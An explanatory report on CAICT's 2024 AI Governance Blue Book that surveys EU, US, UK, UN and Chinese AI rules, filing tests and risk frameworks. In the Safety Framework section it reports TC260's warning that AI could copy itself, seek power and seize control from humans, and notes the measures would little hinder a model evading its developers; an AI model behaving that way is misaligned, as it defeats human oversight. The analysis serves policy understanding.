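# The CAICT Artificial Intelligence Governance Blue Book (2024)

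## What is the Blue Book, and who wrote it?

The *Artificial Intelligence Governance Blue Book (2024)* (人工智能治理蓝皮书（2024年）) is a survey of how China and other countries regulate artificial intelligence, with recommendations for Chinese policy. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), put it online in late December 2024. CAICT uses "governance" (治理) to cover technical standards, company practice and international agreements as well as law.

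*AI for Good Innovate for Impact*, a publication of the United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU, lists the book's title, year and publisher, CAICT, in its references. The entry points to a page on CAICT's website whose name includes the date 27 December 2024. The book's text was not available for this report, so its length, its chapter structure and the institutes within CAICT that drafted it are not established here. Later statements about CAICT's views are based on related CAICT reports, each named where it is used.

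The same reference list names MIIT, a ministry, as the book's author, but CAICT treats the book as its own. In the preface to *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on AI safety governance, CAICT counts the Blue Book among its earlier research. It explains that the report builds on the Blue Book and a 2021 white paper for the broad requirements that AI governance places on industry, and on a 2022 safety framework and the AI Risk Governance Report of December 2024 for the difficulties companies meet in practice. The Blue Book therefore belongs to the policy side of CAICT's work, which covers what the rules are and where they are heading.

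### The academy

CAICT was founded in 1957 and reports directly to MIIT, the ministry that both promotes and oversees China's technology industry. It is a public research institution and cannot license products, fine companies or issue rules. Its influence comes from its expertise, which both officials and firms use. Its staff draft technical standards, test products and write policy studies. In its 2026 safety governance report, CAICT says it has led work on an industry standard for managing the risks of AI systems, with requirements for a company's organisation, procedures and risk controls. It also reports that its AI institute found "hallucinated" (invented or false) output at rates above 10 per cent in language models and above 30 per cent in models that also handle other media, such as images. CAICT did not name the models or provide the test questions, so these figures are hard to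 compare with others.

CAICT does much of this work through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an association of companies, universities and institutes whose secretariat it runs. In December 2024, the same month as the Blue Book, CAICT drafted voluntary AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺) and published them through the alliance. In July 2025, 18 companies published accounts of how they were carrying out the commitments, which have six headings, including risk management, data security, transparency and research on frontier risks. By January 2026, 22 companies had signed, according to CAICT. The alliance also designed and organises an AI Safety Benchmark, which tests for harmful content, data security and ethics.

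CAICT also belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries set up from 2023 to test advanced models and study their dangers. The association, which appeared in early 2025, is a network of existing institutions, including universities and research laboratories, rather than a new government agency. Membership lets CAICT take part in international exchanges on AI risk but gives it no new regulatory authority.

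CAICT writes its studies with some involvement from the companies they concern. In the acknowledgements of its 2026 report, it thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, a state-owned bank and two of the national telecoms operators, along with legal scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. A recommendation in a CAICT study may come from the ministry, from academic lawyers or from a firm that would have to comply with it, and readers can seldom tell which from the text. This is one reason observers disagree about how far CAICT speaks for the government.

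### Who makes the rules

The Communist Party sets the direction of Chinese AI policy, and state bodies turn it into rules. For example, the Party's Central Committee called for an "AI safety supervision system" (人工智能安全监管制度) in the decision from its July 2024 meeting, the Third Plenum. The decision is quoted in *人工智能全球治理的现状、困境和中国路径* (韩, 周 and 徐, 2024), a study of China's path in global AI governance. Ministries and lawmakers learn from such a phrase what to work on, but it creates no duty for companies.

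On the state side, the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass laws. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, which rank just below laws. It also issues policy "opinions", which steer ministries and local governments but do not regulate companies directly. One example is its August 2025 "AI Plus" opinion on spreading AI through the economy.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator for online content and for generative AI services open to the public. CAC is its state name. As a Party organ, it is called the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and it used that name to sign MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which four bodies issued jointly. According to CAICT's 2026 report, it used its Party name for the 2025 enforcement campaigns against the misuse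 of AI and its state name for draft rules on chatbots that imitate human companions.

MIIT focuses on the industry itself. It led the joint standardisation guidelines, and in August 2025 it and other departments published draft measures on the ethics of AI research and development. It also has its own AI standards committee, which issued a plan for AI safety standards in industry in July 2025. Another committee, TC260, writes national standards on cybersecurity and many of those on AI safety. Its best-known AI document is the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a catalogue of risks and countermeasures. The committee released the first version on 9 September 2024 to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, according to *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper. President Xi Jinping had announced that initiative just under a year earlier,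 in October 2023.

These documents differ a good deal in how binding they are, which is easy to miss in translation because almost any official document can be called a "regulation".

| Type of document | Who issues it | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law (法律) | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding; courts decide cases on it | Cybersecurity Law |
| Administrative regulation (行政法规) | State Council | Binding, below laws | Network data security regulations of 2024 |
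| Departmental rule (部门规章) | CAC, MIIT and other departments, alone or jointly | Binding within its scope, below laws and regulations | Generative AI Measures of 2023 |
| National standard (国家标准) | State standards authorities, on drafts from committees such as TC260 | Binding if mandatory; otherwise voluntary | Mandatory standard of 2025 on labelling AI-generated content |
| Think-tank report | CAICT and similar institutes | None | The Blue Book |

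A departmental rule is weaker than outsiders might think. In a suit against a government agency, a Chinese court bases its decision on laws and regulations and only "refers to" departmental rules. Where no higher law exists, a department may create only light penalties, such as warnings and limited fines. So the Generative AI Measures, the interim rules for generative AI services offered to the public, rely on the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes for most punishments. The Measures still have real effect, because a provider whose service can sway public opinion must complete a filing procedure (备案) with the CAC. 李 (2026) reported in the *Zhejiang Daily* newspaper article *蓝皮书里的人工智能时代新变局* that 1,112 generative AI services had completed it by the end of August 2026.

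A voluntary standard can also gain force if officials judge applications against it, because a company that ignores it then takes a risk. TC260's framework has even less formal standing, because it is guidance from a standards committee, not a national standard.

The Blue Book is not legally binding, and no ministry has to follow its advice. In *中国人工智能治理政策的结构特征与优化路径*, a quantitative study of Chinese AI governance policy, 刘 and 杨 (2025) sorted government texts from 2017 to 2024 into plans and opinions, laws and regulations, standards, and statements of principle. A CAICT survey fits none of these categories. They also found that the government relied mainly on binding rules and that softer constraints were underdeveloped. If they are right, there was room in 2024 for the voluntary commitments and tests that CAICT was then developing, though these came from an industry alliance and not from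 the state.

### From white paper to blue book

The word "blue" in the title reflects a recent change of label. CAICT had for years called its studies "white papers", and every title in the English list in its *Collection of 2024 white papers* (2024) still includes the term. The latest study on that list, from July 2024, is about cloud computing. In China, "white paper" can also mean a formal statement of government policy. The State Council's information office published one on global governance in June 2026, and 刘 (2026), in *中国政府发布白皮书，推动人工智能全球治理*, described Foreign Minister Wang Yi speaking at its launch.

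By December, CAICT had renamed the white papers in its "Jizhi" (集智, roughly "pooled wisdom") series blue books. According to a notice at the front of its *人工智能发展报告* (AI Development Report, 2024), the editorial approach and standards stayed the same. CAICT gave no reason in the notice, but it probably wanted to keep its research separate from government white papers, and the new label does suit the contents better. Other Chinese institutes use the label in the same way. For example, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, whose relationship to the CAC is roughly like CAICT's to MIIT, produces the two "blue books" on internet development that appear each year at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen.

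The AI Development Report, published in the same month as the Blue Book, is a separate work. It mostly covers technology and its uses, such as model design, chips, training data and adoption by industry, and one of its five chapters covers safety governance. The AI Risk Governance Report, also from December 2024, is a practical guide for companies.

The Blue Book's earliest predecessor is the *Trustworthy AI White Paper* of July 2021, which CAICT wrote with a research arm of the online retailer JD.com. That paper appeared before ChatGPT and before China had any rules specific to generative AI. It set out the qualities that make an AI system deserve trust, among them reliability, transparency, data protection and clear responsibility, and described ways for companies to build them in. The *Large Model Governance Blue Paper*, subtitled "From Rules to Practice", followed in 2023, the year China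 brought in the Generative AI Measures. It dealt with large models, the systems trained on vast quantities of data that underlie chatbots and image generators. CAICT called this paper "blue" a year before it renamed the series. The 2024 Blue Book mainly added breadth. Its title drops the restriction to large models, and it surveys AI governance in general, in China and abroad.

CAICT continued this work with a safety governance report in January 2026, which turns the requirements into a scheme for companies that develop, deploy or use AI. In October 2026, CAICT and the China Institute of International Studies, the foreign ministry's think tank, published *中国的人工智能行业治理*, an account of China's values, institutions and experience in governing AI. Its stated purpose is international exchange on AI rules, so it is closer to an official presentation of Chinese policy than a survey for domestic readers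 would be.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety", protection against accidents and unintended harm, and "security", protection against attackers and threats to the state, so anyone translating these texts into English has to choose between the two. The choice can be arbitrary. English readers know TC260 as a *cybersecurity* committee that wrote an AI *safety* framework, but both names contain *anquan* in Chinese.

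CAICT has had the same problem when translating from English into Chinese. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which many saw as a shift from broad social harms towards crime and national security. Both names are the same in Chinese, so CAICT had to give them in English in its 2026 report to explain the change. In the web address of its AI Safety Commitments page, CAICT avoids choosing between the two words by using both, "security and safety".

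Context often shows whether *anquan* means "safety" or "security". With "data" or "network" it nearly always means security, and in a passage on hallucination, or on models that resist being shut down, it means safety. "Content *anquan*" is harder to translate because it covers both material that is harmful to users and material that is politically forbidden, and an English reader who sees "content safety" will think mainly of the first. The official formula about balancing "development and *anquan*", which a deputy head of China's planning agency repeated at the launch of the June 2026 white paper, is the hardest because the word there covers everything from faulty products to state security. Translating it as "safety" makes the formula sound as if it came from a Western AI laboratory, and "security" makes it sound as if it came from a defence ministry.

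## What does it say about AI regulation outside China?

CAICT helped produce two other surveys of foreign AI governance in the last weeks of 2024, and they are the closest guide to how it approached the subject in the Blue Book. In the AI Risk Governance Report, CAICT draws on joint international action, the efforts of individual economies, and the practice of companies. The international part covers the United Nations, the OECD (whose members are mostly rich democracies), the BRICS group of emerging economies, and the AI safety summits that began in Britain in 2023. CAICT's main finding is that ideas of AI risk are converging across the world, with more attention to future dangers and to how one risk triggers another.

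The other survey, the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' *Research Report on Global AI Governance* (2024), lists 15 issuing institutions, most of them universities, so its judgements are only partly CAICT's. In the edition on the World Internet Conference's website, the institutions call multilateral processes the "primary channels" for global AI governance and credit the UN with a "major leading role".

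This overstated the UN's role in 2024, when its General Assembly had passed only non-binding resolutions on AI. The European Union had passed a law with heavy fines, and Chinese companies that sold AI in Europe had to prepare for it.

### How the EU AI Act works

The EU AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It applies directly in every member state, and it covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU or whose systems produce results for use there. Its duties are stricter for uses of AI that could cause more harm. Lawyers usually describe four tiers of risk, as in *全球人工智能监管系列解读（二）*, a guide by 张, 王 and 徐 of the Chinese law firm Guantao.

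| Risk tier | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Scoring people on their social behaviour and treating them unfairly as a result | Ban |
| High | Software that ranks job applicants | Checks before sale, and continuing duties afterwards |
| Limited | A customer service chatbot | The company must make clear that users are dealing with a machine |
| Minimal | A spam filter | No new duties |

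The tiers can overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk, and its provider must also make sure applicants know it is a machine.

A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs outside approval under EU law, such as a medical device, or if it serves a purpose listed in the Act, such as recruitment, education, credit scoring or policing. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk duties if it does only a narrow preparatory task and does not profile individuals. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep technical records and design the system so that a person can oversee it. Before selling the system, the provider must also show that it meets these requirements, in many cases through an internal assessment.

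Other companies in the supply chain have duties too. *Navigating Global AI Governance*, a guide from the IT auditors' association ISACA, lists importers, distributors, product manufacturers and authorised representatives, who act in the EU for foreign providers. A Chinese firm selling recruitment software in Europe would need such a representative.

The tiers deal with uses, so large models were hard to fit into them. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can perform many different tasks and that other companies can build into their products. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal had no separate rules for such models, and lawmakers added them after ChatGPT appeared. Providers must now keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models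 are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk".

The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The provider must test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider can contest the classification, and the Commission can also apply it to a model below the threshold.

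A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is nearly four times the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, the day before the date in the Blue Book's web address. V3 uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek reported that V3 did better on most of its tests than the Llama model, which took far more computation to train. So the computing threshold was already a poor measure of ability when CAICT published its survey, although a company can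 usefully calculate the figure before training begins.

The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €1 billion could pay up to €70 million. The maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent for breaches of most other duties, including those for general-purpose models, and €7.5 million or 1 per cent for giving the authorities false information. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

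### What has changed in the Act

As of December 2024, the timetable ran from February 2025 to August 2027. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, as part of a "digital omnibus" to simplify EU technology law. It did so mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to prove compliance were not ready. Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates in 2026.

| Duty | Start date as of December 2024 | Start date after the 2026 changes |
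|---|---|---|
| Bans on unacceptable practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses on the Act's list, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The EU kept the tiers, the computing threshold and the maximum fines, and added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. A December 2024 account of the Act's structure is therefore still mostly correct, but Chinese exporters of recruitment software have 16 months longer to comply than its dates indicate.

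The Act is also only one part of EU law on AI. The Guantao guide groups it with the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to explain how their algorithms recommend content, and with an update to the rules on liability for defective products. The update, which the EU adopted in October 2024, treats software as a product, so someone injured by a faulty AI system can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

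Few jurisdictions followed the EU in adopting a general AI law in 2024. In a February 2025 research note, the Hong Kong Legislative Council (2025) named the EU and mainland China as the exceptions in having dedicated laws on the overall risks of AI. China is only loosely comparable to the EU, because it regulates particular services, such as generative AI for the public, and has no general AI law. South Korea is closer, having passed a general AI law on 26 December 2024, probably too late for CAICT to include it.

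### Chinese readings of the Act

Chinese academics wrote a good deal about Western AI governance in 2024. The journal 战略决策研究 (2024), for example, published a comparison of the European and American models alongside two articles on global governance in its third issue of the year. Much of this work was meant to find out what China should copy.

徐 and 张 (2024), of Chongqing University of Posts and Telecommunications, take this approach in *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径* ("AI Legislation: The EU's Experience and China's Path"). They regard the Act as an important model for China, whose own rules, in their view, have unclear aims, an incomplete structure and no clearly designated regulator. They recommend that China combine general provisions with rules for particular fields and set a firm minimum level of safety. But they warn that "over-securitisation" (泛安全化), or treating every problem as a matter of security,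 could hold back innovation.

The Blue Book calls for regulators to adjust their controls to the setting in which a company uses AI, so that the controls are neither too strict nor too weak. The EU does this to some extent, since its high-risk list is a list of uses. But a use stays on that list until the Commission formally amends it, which gives companies certainty but makes the law slow to respond. A Chinese regulator with more discretion could act sooner, but companies would find it harder to predict what they must do.

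Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences took a more admiring view. In *人工智能监管政策与措施的国际比较及启示*, published in August, 王, 陈 and 熊 (2024) placed the EU, the United States and Britain at the forefront of AI regulation. They compared the three's regulatory bodies, scope of rules and methods, and found common trends despite the differences. They were also more comfortable with the language of security than 徐 and 张, and described safe and controllable AI as an important part of China's "technology security" (科技安全).

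CAICT's general positions fit within this range. It looked for convergence between countries, as 王, 陈 and 熊 did, and shared 徐 and 张's preference for flexible controls. In its safety governance report of January 2026, CAICT called for a "dynamic" view of AI *anquan*, because the technology and its uses change so quickly. But it argued that industry could grow sustainably only with a "safety core" inside the "flywheel" of development, and it did not stress the danger of too much security. That argument is close to the official formula on balancing development and security. None of these positions is a verdict on the EU Act, so CAICT can't be counted among the Act's admirers or its critics.

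Sharper criticism of the Act came from Taiwan. 郭, of Southern Taiwan University of Science and Technology, argues in *人工智慧全面監管時代來臨？* that a comprehensive law may regulate the wrong things and have unexpected harmful effects. He invokes the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that regulators know too little about a technology early on to control it well, and that by the time they understand it, it is too widespread to change easily. The late rules on general-purpose models are a good example. Still, 郭 expects the world's different approaches to grow more alike, whether through comprehensive laws or softer rules.

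Another common method was to break the laws into parts. The Cloud Security Alliance Greater China, an industry body, compared Chinese, American and EU policy item by item in *中美欧人工智能治理的典型法律政策比较与通用风险治理框架适用* (2025), then matched the risks and controls it found to a recent Chinese compliance framework. CAICT's December 2024 risk report similarly used foreign experience to build a procedure for companies to organise their governance, then identify, assess and respond to risks. This method is useful to compliance departments, but it can make binding foreign laws and voluntary guidelines look more alike than they are.

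### The United States and Britain

The United States had no general AI law in 2024 and relied mainly on self-regulation and voluntary standards, as the Hong Kong Legislative Council said. The Council's description left out the most important federal measure of the time, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and share their safety test results. That threshold was ten times the EU's, so a model trained with as much computation as Llama 3.1 would have exceeded the EU threshold but been well below the American one.

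President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than four weeks after the Blue Book came out. He replaced it with a policy of removing obstacles to American leadership in AI and later tried to limit regulation by the states. A California law of September 2025 still uses the 10²⁶ figure, and requires the largest developers above it to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Any comparison from 2024 that treats the United States as a leading regulator alongside the EU is now out of date. CAICT was slow to reflect the change. It wrote in the preface to its January 2026 report that the major economies were continuing to put their governance frameworks into practice, although the United States had already withdrawn its order and the European Commission had proposed its delay.

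Britain chose to regulate AI through existing regulators. In a March 2023 white paper, the government gave them five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, and let each apply them in its own field. For instance, the medicines regulator would deal with AI in medical devices, and the data protection authority with personal data. This avoided a new bureaucracy, but general-purpose models don't belong to any one field. The Labour government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models, then postponed its bill. The description of Britain as a country that regulates AI without an AI law has therefore stayed accurate longer than most from that year.

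### The United Nations

The UN's main contribution in 2024 was *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of an expert body that the Secretary-General had set up in October 2023. The members served in a personal capacity, and none had to agree with every point in the report. It proposed an international scientific panel on AI, a regular policy dialogue between governments and a fund to help poorer countries (UN advisory body, 2024). It did not recommend a new agency with powers to inspect or punish.

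They also looked at seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them, and 118 belonged to none. This is the strongest argument for the emphasis that CAICT and its fellow institutions put on the UN. In their study of global AI governance, 韩, 周 and 徐 also complain that developing countries are generally absent from the discussion. They add that states use rules to compete with each other, that existing forums coordinate badly, and that governments do less than they promise. The last two criticisms apply to the UN as much as to the Western groups.

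CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2025), a later study of the AI industry, also tabulates which countries joined the AI statements of the main multilateral forums. Such lists do not divide neatly into China and the West. China signed the declaration of the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, together with the United States and Britain. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed, but the United States and Britain refused.

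The General Assembly created the scientific panel and the dialogue in August 2025, so the UN now has a permanent role in AI governance that it lacked when CAICT and its partners gave it the leading role. But neither body can make binding rules. The first binding international treaty on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation to which China does not belong.

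## What does it say about China's own rules?

In its AI Risk Governance Report of December 2024, CAICT calls China's approach "agile governance" (敏捷治理). Regulators classify AI by where companies use it and how much harm it could do, and they rely on industry self-discipline as well as rules. Companies whose services could strongly affect public opinion, health or public safety have the heaviest duties. They must file with the authorities, assess the safety of their services and go through ethics reviews.

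In their October 2026 account, CAICT and the foreign ministry's think tank say the principles behind this system are that AI should put people first and do good, and that development and *anquan* should have equal weight. They list four layers of governance: laws, policies, norms for use and ethical standards.

Three general laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information rank highest. 刘 and 杨 call them the "troika" of Chinese data law. Rules specific to AI rank lower, as departmental rules, and a growing body of standards ranks below those. The joint guidelines of July 2024 set a target of more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Guidelines for the Development of a Comprehensive System of National Standards* (2024). An expert committee under the science ministry issued eight ethical principles in 2019 and six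 basic ethical requirements in 2021, including fairness, privacy and human control. These had little force until 2023, when the government required outside experts to re-examine certain projects, such as highly autonomous systems that make decisions affecting safety or health.

CAICT admits that law-making is slow and lags behind the technology, and that many gaps remain. But it presents these as problems for every government and as reasons for industry to do more, so the admission does China little harm. Its January 2026 report added that defences against AI risks are still experimental, that testing is getting harder and that older management methods fit AI badly. Academics have been blunter about the law itself. Besides the faults mentioned earlier, 徐 and 张 criticise rigid methods of regulation and poorly defined jurisdiction.

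Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also call China's AI laws fragmented, but they see an advantage in building rules piece by piece. In their case studies of self-driving cars and financial AI, regulators started with local pilot projects and later turned the results into national standards.

### Three sets of rules

The provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force since 1 March 2022, were the first Chinese rules with "algorithm" in their name. They cover online services that use algorithms to recommend, rank or filter content, or to assign work, as food delivery apps do. A provider must let users delete the labels it has attached to them and switch off personalised recommendations. It may not use their data to charge some customers unfairly high prices. Delivery platforms must design their algorithms to protect couriers' pay and rest. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise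 people, the provider must file the algorithm with the CAC within ten working days of launch.

The rules on deep synthesis took effect on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" (深度合成) means using AI to create or alter text, images, sound or video, including deepfakes. The rules apply to companies that offer such services, firms that supply the technology, and users. Providers must verify users' identities, screen users' inputs and the resulting outputs, and label content that could mislead the public. If a tool can edit someone's face or voice, the provider must remind users to get that person's separate consent.

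The Generative AI Measures took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services that generate content for the public in China, including services from abroad, but exempt research and tools that a company uses only internally. A provider must use lawfully obtained training data, respect intellectual property and prevent discrimination. The output must uphold "core socialist values", and when illegal content appears, the provider must stop it, adjust the model and report the matter. The CAC's draft of April 2023 required output to be true and accurate, which no provider of a language model could have guaranteed. The final text only requires providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy.

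The three sets of rules overlap, since a public chatbot is both a generative AI service and a form of deep synthesis. In October 2025, the government amended the Cybersecurity Law to add an article on AI, Article 20, which took effect on 1 January 2026. In it, the state promises to support research, training data and computing power, improve ethical norms and strengthen safety supervision. The article gives AI a place in a national law for the first time, but it creates no specific duties for companies, and those still come from the departmental rules.

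### How a company launches a chatbot

In December 2024, the Generative AI Measures required a Chinese company that had trained its own language model to assess the safety of a chatbot before opening it to the public, but they did not set criteria for passing. Those criteria were in the *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services*, a technical document that TC260 published on 29 February 2024. The document was not a national standard, but officials used it to judge filings.

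TC260 listed 31 risks in five groups: content that violates core socialist values, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in a survey of its translations of these standards that some of the risks, such as algorithmic bias and copyright infringement, are familiar abroad. Others, such as those addressed by the guidelines on questions about Chinese politics and history, are specific to China's censored internet.

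The company first had to check its training data. It could not use a source if more than 5 per cent of the content was illegal or harmful. It then had to sample the whole collection, by hand and with software, before testing the finished model.

| What the company checked | Minimum sample | Passing mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, with software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
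| The chatbot's answers | 1,000 test questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

A chatbot could give up to 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 test questions and still pass. It had to refuse at least 285 of 300 forbidden questions, and could refuse no more than 15 of 300 permitted ones. The permitted questions had to include some on China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so that a company couldn't pass by blocking every sensitive subject.

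The company also needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 on each risk in the first two groups (core socialist values and discrimination) and at least 20 on each of the others. The 90 per cent mark applied to the sample as a whole, so the test was better at catching a model that did badly across many risks than one with a single serious weakness. For example, if only 20 of the 2,000 questions were about trade secrets, they would make up 1 per cent of the bank, and a chatbot could get all of them wrong and still pass.

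Some requirements covered how the company ran its service. It had to keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and suspend users who entered illegal content three times in a row or five times in a day. It also had to let users opt out of having their conversations used for training, through a setting no more than four clicks from the main page. TC260 also added a check on software and hardware supply chain security, which CSET did not find in the October 2023 draft.

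The company then submitted its safety assessment, keyword list and test questions to the provincial office of the CAC, which reviewed them before the national office made a decision. The company could not open the service to the public until the CAC had accepted it, so the procedure, though called "filing", was in practice close to licensing. A company that built its chatbot on someone else's filed model only had to register (登记) with the local office.

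By November 2024, CAICT reported, providers had filed 252 generative AI products and registered another 57. They had also filed nearly 2,500 deep synthesis algorithms, a much larger number partly because the deep synthesis rules also cover suppliers of the technology. *2026年世界互联网大会蓝皮书发布* (2026), by the state broadcaster's 央视新闻, put the totals for June 2026 at 924 filed services and 573 registered ones. 李 reported 1,112 and 731 by the end of August. Filings had grown more than fourfold since November 2024, and registrations almost thirteenfold. Most of the registering companies were presumably adapting existing models, not training their own. The totals are cumulative, so they don't show how many applications the CAC turned down or how many of the services still operate.

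Once the chatbot was open, the company had to label its output. In December 2024 the deep synthesis rules required this but left the form of the label fairly open. Stricter labelling measures and a mandatory national standard took effect on 1 September 2025. A provider must now add a label that people can see or hear, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. On an image, the height of the visible text must be at least 5 per cent of the length of the image's shortest side. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but must accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

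Social media platforms must look for the hidden label too. If they find one, they mark the post as AI-generated. If they don't, but the user declares that AI made the content, they mark it as possibly AI-generated. If they only detect signs of AI, they mark it as suspected AI-generated content. Anyone who wants to deceive others can remove the hidden label from the metadata, so the system depends heavily on how well platforms detect those signs. Compliance has been uneven, and according to 李, the authorities have run campaigns against poor labelling, missing filings and the deliberate poisoning of training data.

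A company launching the same chatbot today would also follow three voluntary national standards from April 2025, on generative AI services, data annotation (people labelling training examples) and training data. CSET questions how closely Chinese developers will follow them in the rush to release new models. It also found that the standards body had become less open. The full text of the services standard came out two months late, and in December 2025 CSET had still not found the final texts of the other two.

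### The Safety Framework

The filing rules deal mostly with what a service produces. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) covers a much wider range of risks, from chip supplies to nuclear weapons. It lists 13 risks inherent in the technology and 13 that arise when people use it, sorts all 26 into seven groups, and proposes technical measures for each group.

| Group | Examples of risks | Examples of measures |
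|---|---|---|
| Inherent: models and algorithms | Hallucination, bias, decisions that nobody can explain | Make models easier to explain; follow secure development standards |
| Inherent: data | Illegal collection, poisoned training data | Filter the data; leave out sensitive material on weapons |
| Inherent: AI systems | Hidden backdoors, foreign export restrictions | Track and repair flaws; consider the security of suppliers |
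| Use: cyberspace | False content, automated cyberattacks | Protect models from tampering; guard sensitive data in outputs |
| Use: real world | Crime, help in making weapons | Limit what a service can do; trace who uses it and for what |
| Use: cognitive | "Information cocoons", propaganda | Detect untrue output; prevent abusive profiling of users |
| Use: ethical | Discrimination, loss of human control | Check data and outputs for discrimination; prepare emergency controls |

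"Information cocoons" (信息茧房) are the narrow selections of content that people see when algorithms keep giving them more of what they like.

The division helps show who should act. A developer can reduce bias in a model, but only the company that runs a service can see that a customer is using it for fraud. But the measures don't match the risks as closely as the layout suggests. For example, TC260 warns that AI can find software flaws and write malicious code, yet both measures in the cyberspace group protect the AI system and its data. Neither would stop someone from using AI to attack others.

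The gap is widest for loss of control. TC260 warns that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to "seize control from humans". This is strong language for a standards committee, and close to the worries of Western researchers who study catastrophic risk. But TC260 lists this risk last among the ethical risks, after discrimination and changes in people's views on work and having children. Of the two measures for ethical risks, one addresses discrimination and the other calls for emergency controls on AI in government, critical infrastructure and areas that affect public safety or health. Those controls could help if a system failed, but would do little about a model that evaded its developers.

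In a separate proposal that might matter more, TC260's framework calls for the authorities to register AI systems whose computing and reasoning abilities exceed a certain threshold, and to require safety protection from design to maintenance. That could cover the most capable models whatever their use, as the EU's computing threshold does. But TC260 did not specify the threshold or say who would keep the register.

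The framework is not binding, but it had official backing. MLex's *Update to China's AI framework* (2024), a regulatory news report, says that Gao Lin, who headed the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, called the framework one of the government's "landmark achievements".

TC260 published version 2.0 of the framework in September 2025. Fudan University describes it as a complete revision of the principles, risk categories, technical measures and governance mechanisms. TC260 added a third category of risk for wider effects on society, such as job losses, and proposed grading risks by the setting, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of use. It also made preventing loss of control a basic principle. An account of the framework written in December 2024 would therefore understate how seriously TC260 now takes loss of control.

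### CAICT's four steps

CAICT also separates inherent risks from those that come with use. The procedure for companies in its AI Risk Governance Report has four steps:

1. **System governance.** The company sets up a team under a senior manager, trains its staff and checks the suppliers of its data, software and hardware.
2. **Identification.** It looks for weaknesses in its data, models, software and computing equipment, and for harm that could follow from their use. One group of staff, a "red team", attacks the system while a "blue team" defends it.
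3. **Assessment.** It estimates how likely each risk is and how much damage it could do, compares this with what it is willing to accept, and ranks the risk as high, medium or low priority.
4. **Response.** It avoids, reduces, insures against or accepts the risk, then measures what remains before it decides whether to release the system.

A bank that wanted to use a chatbot for loan advice, for instance, might find that the chatbot sometimes invented interest rates. If the bank ranked this as a high priority and could not fix it soon, CAICT would advise postponing or cancelling the launch. If a cheap filter caught nearly all the errors, the bank could add it, measure how many errors still got through, and then decide whether to launch.

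TC260's framework has no such ranking, so a company that used it alone would have a long list of dangers and little idea of where to start. CAICT provides one, and acknowledges that removing every risk is neither technically possible nor worth attempting. But it gives no figures for an acceptable level of risk, which leaves the hardest decision to the company. A firm under pressure to launch could accept a high level of risk and still follow all four steps. The filing tests are much cruder, but companies cannot choose their own passing mark.

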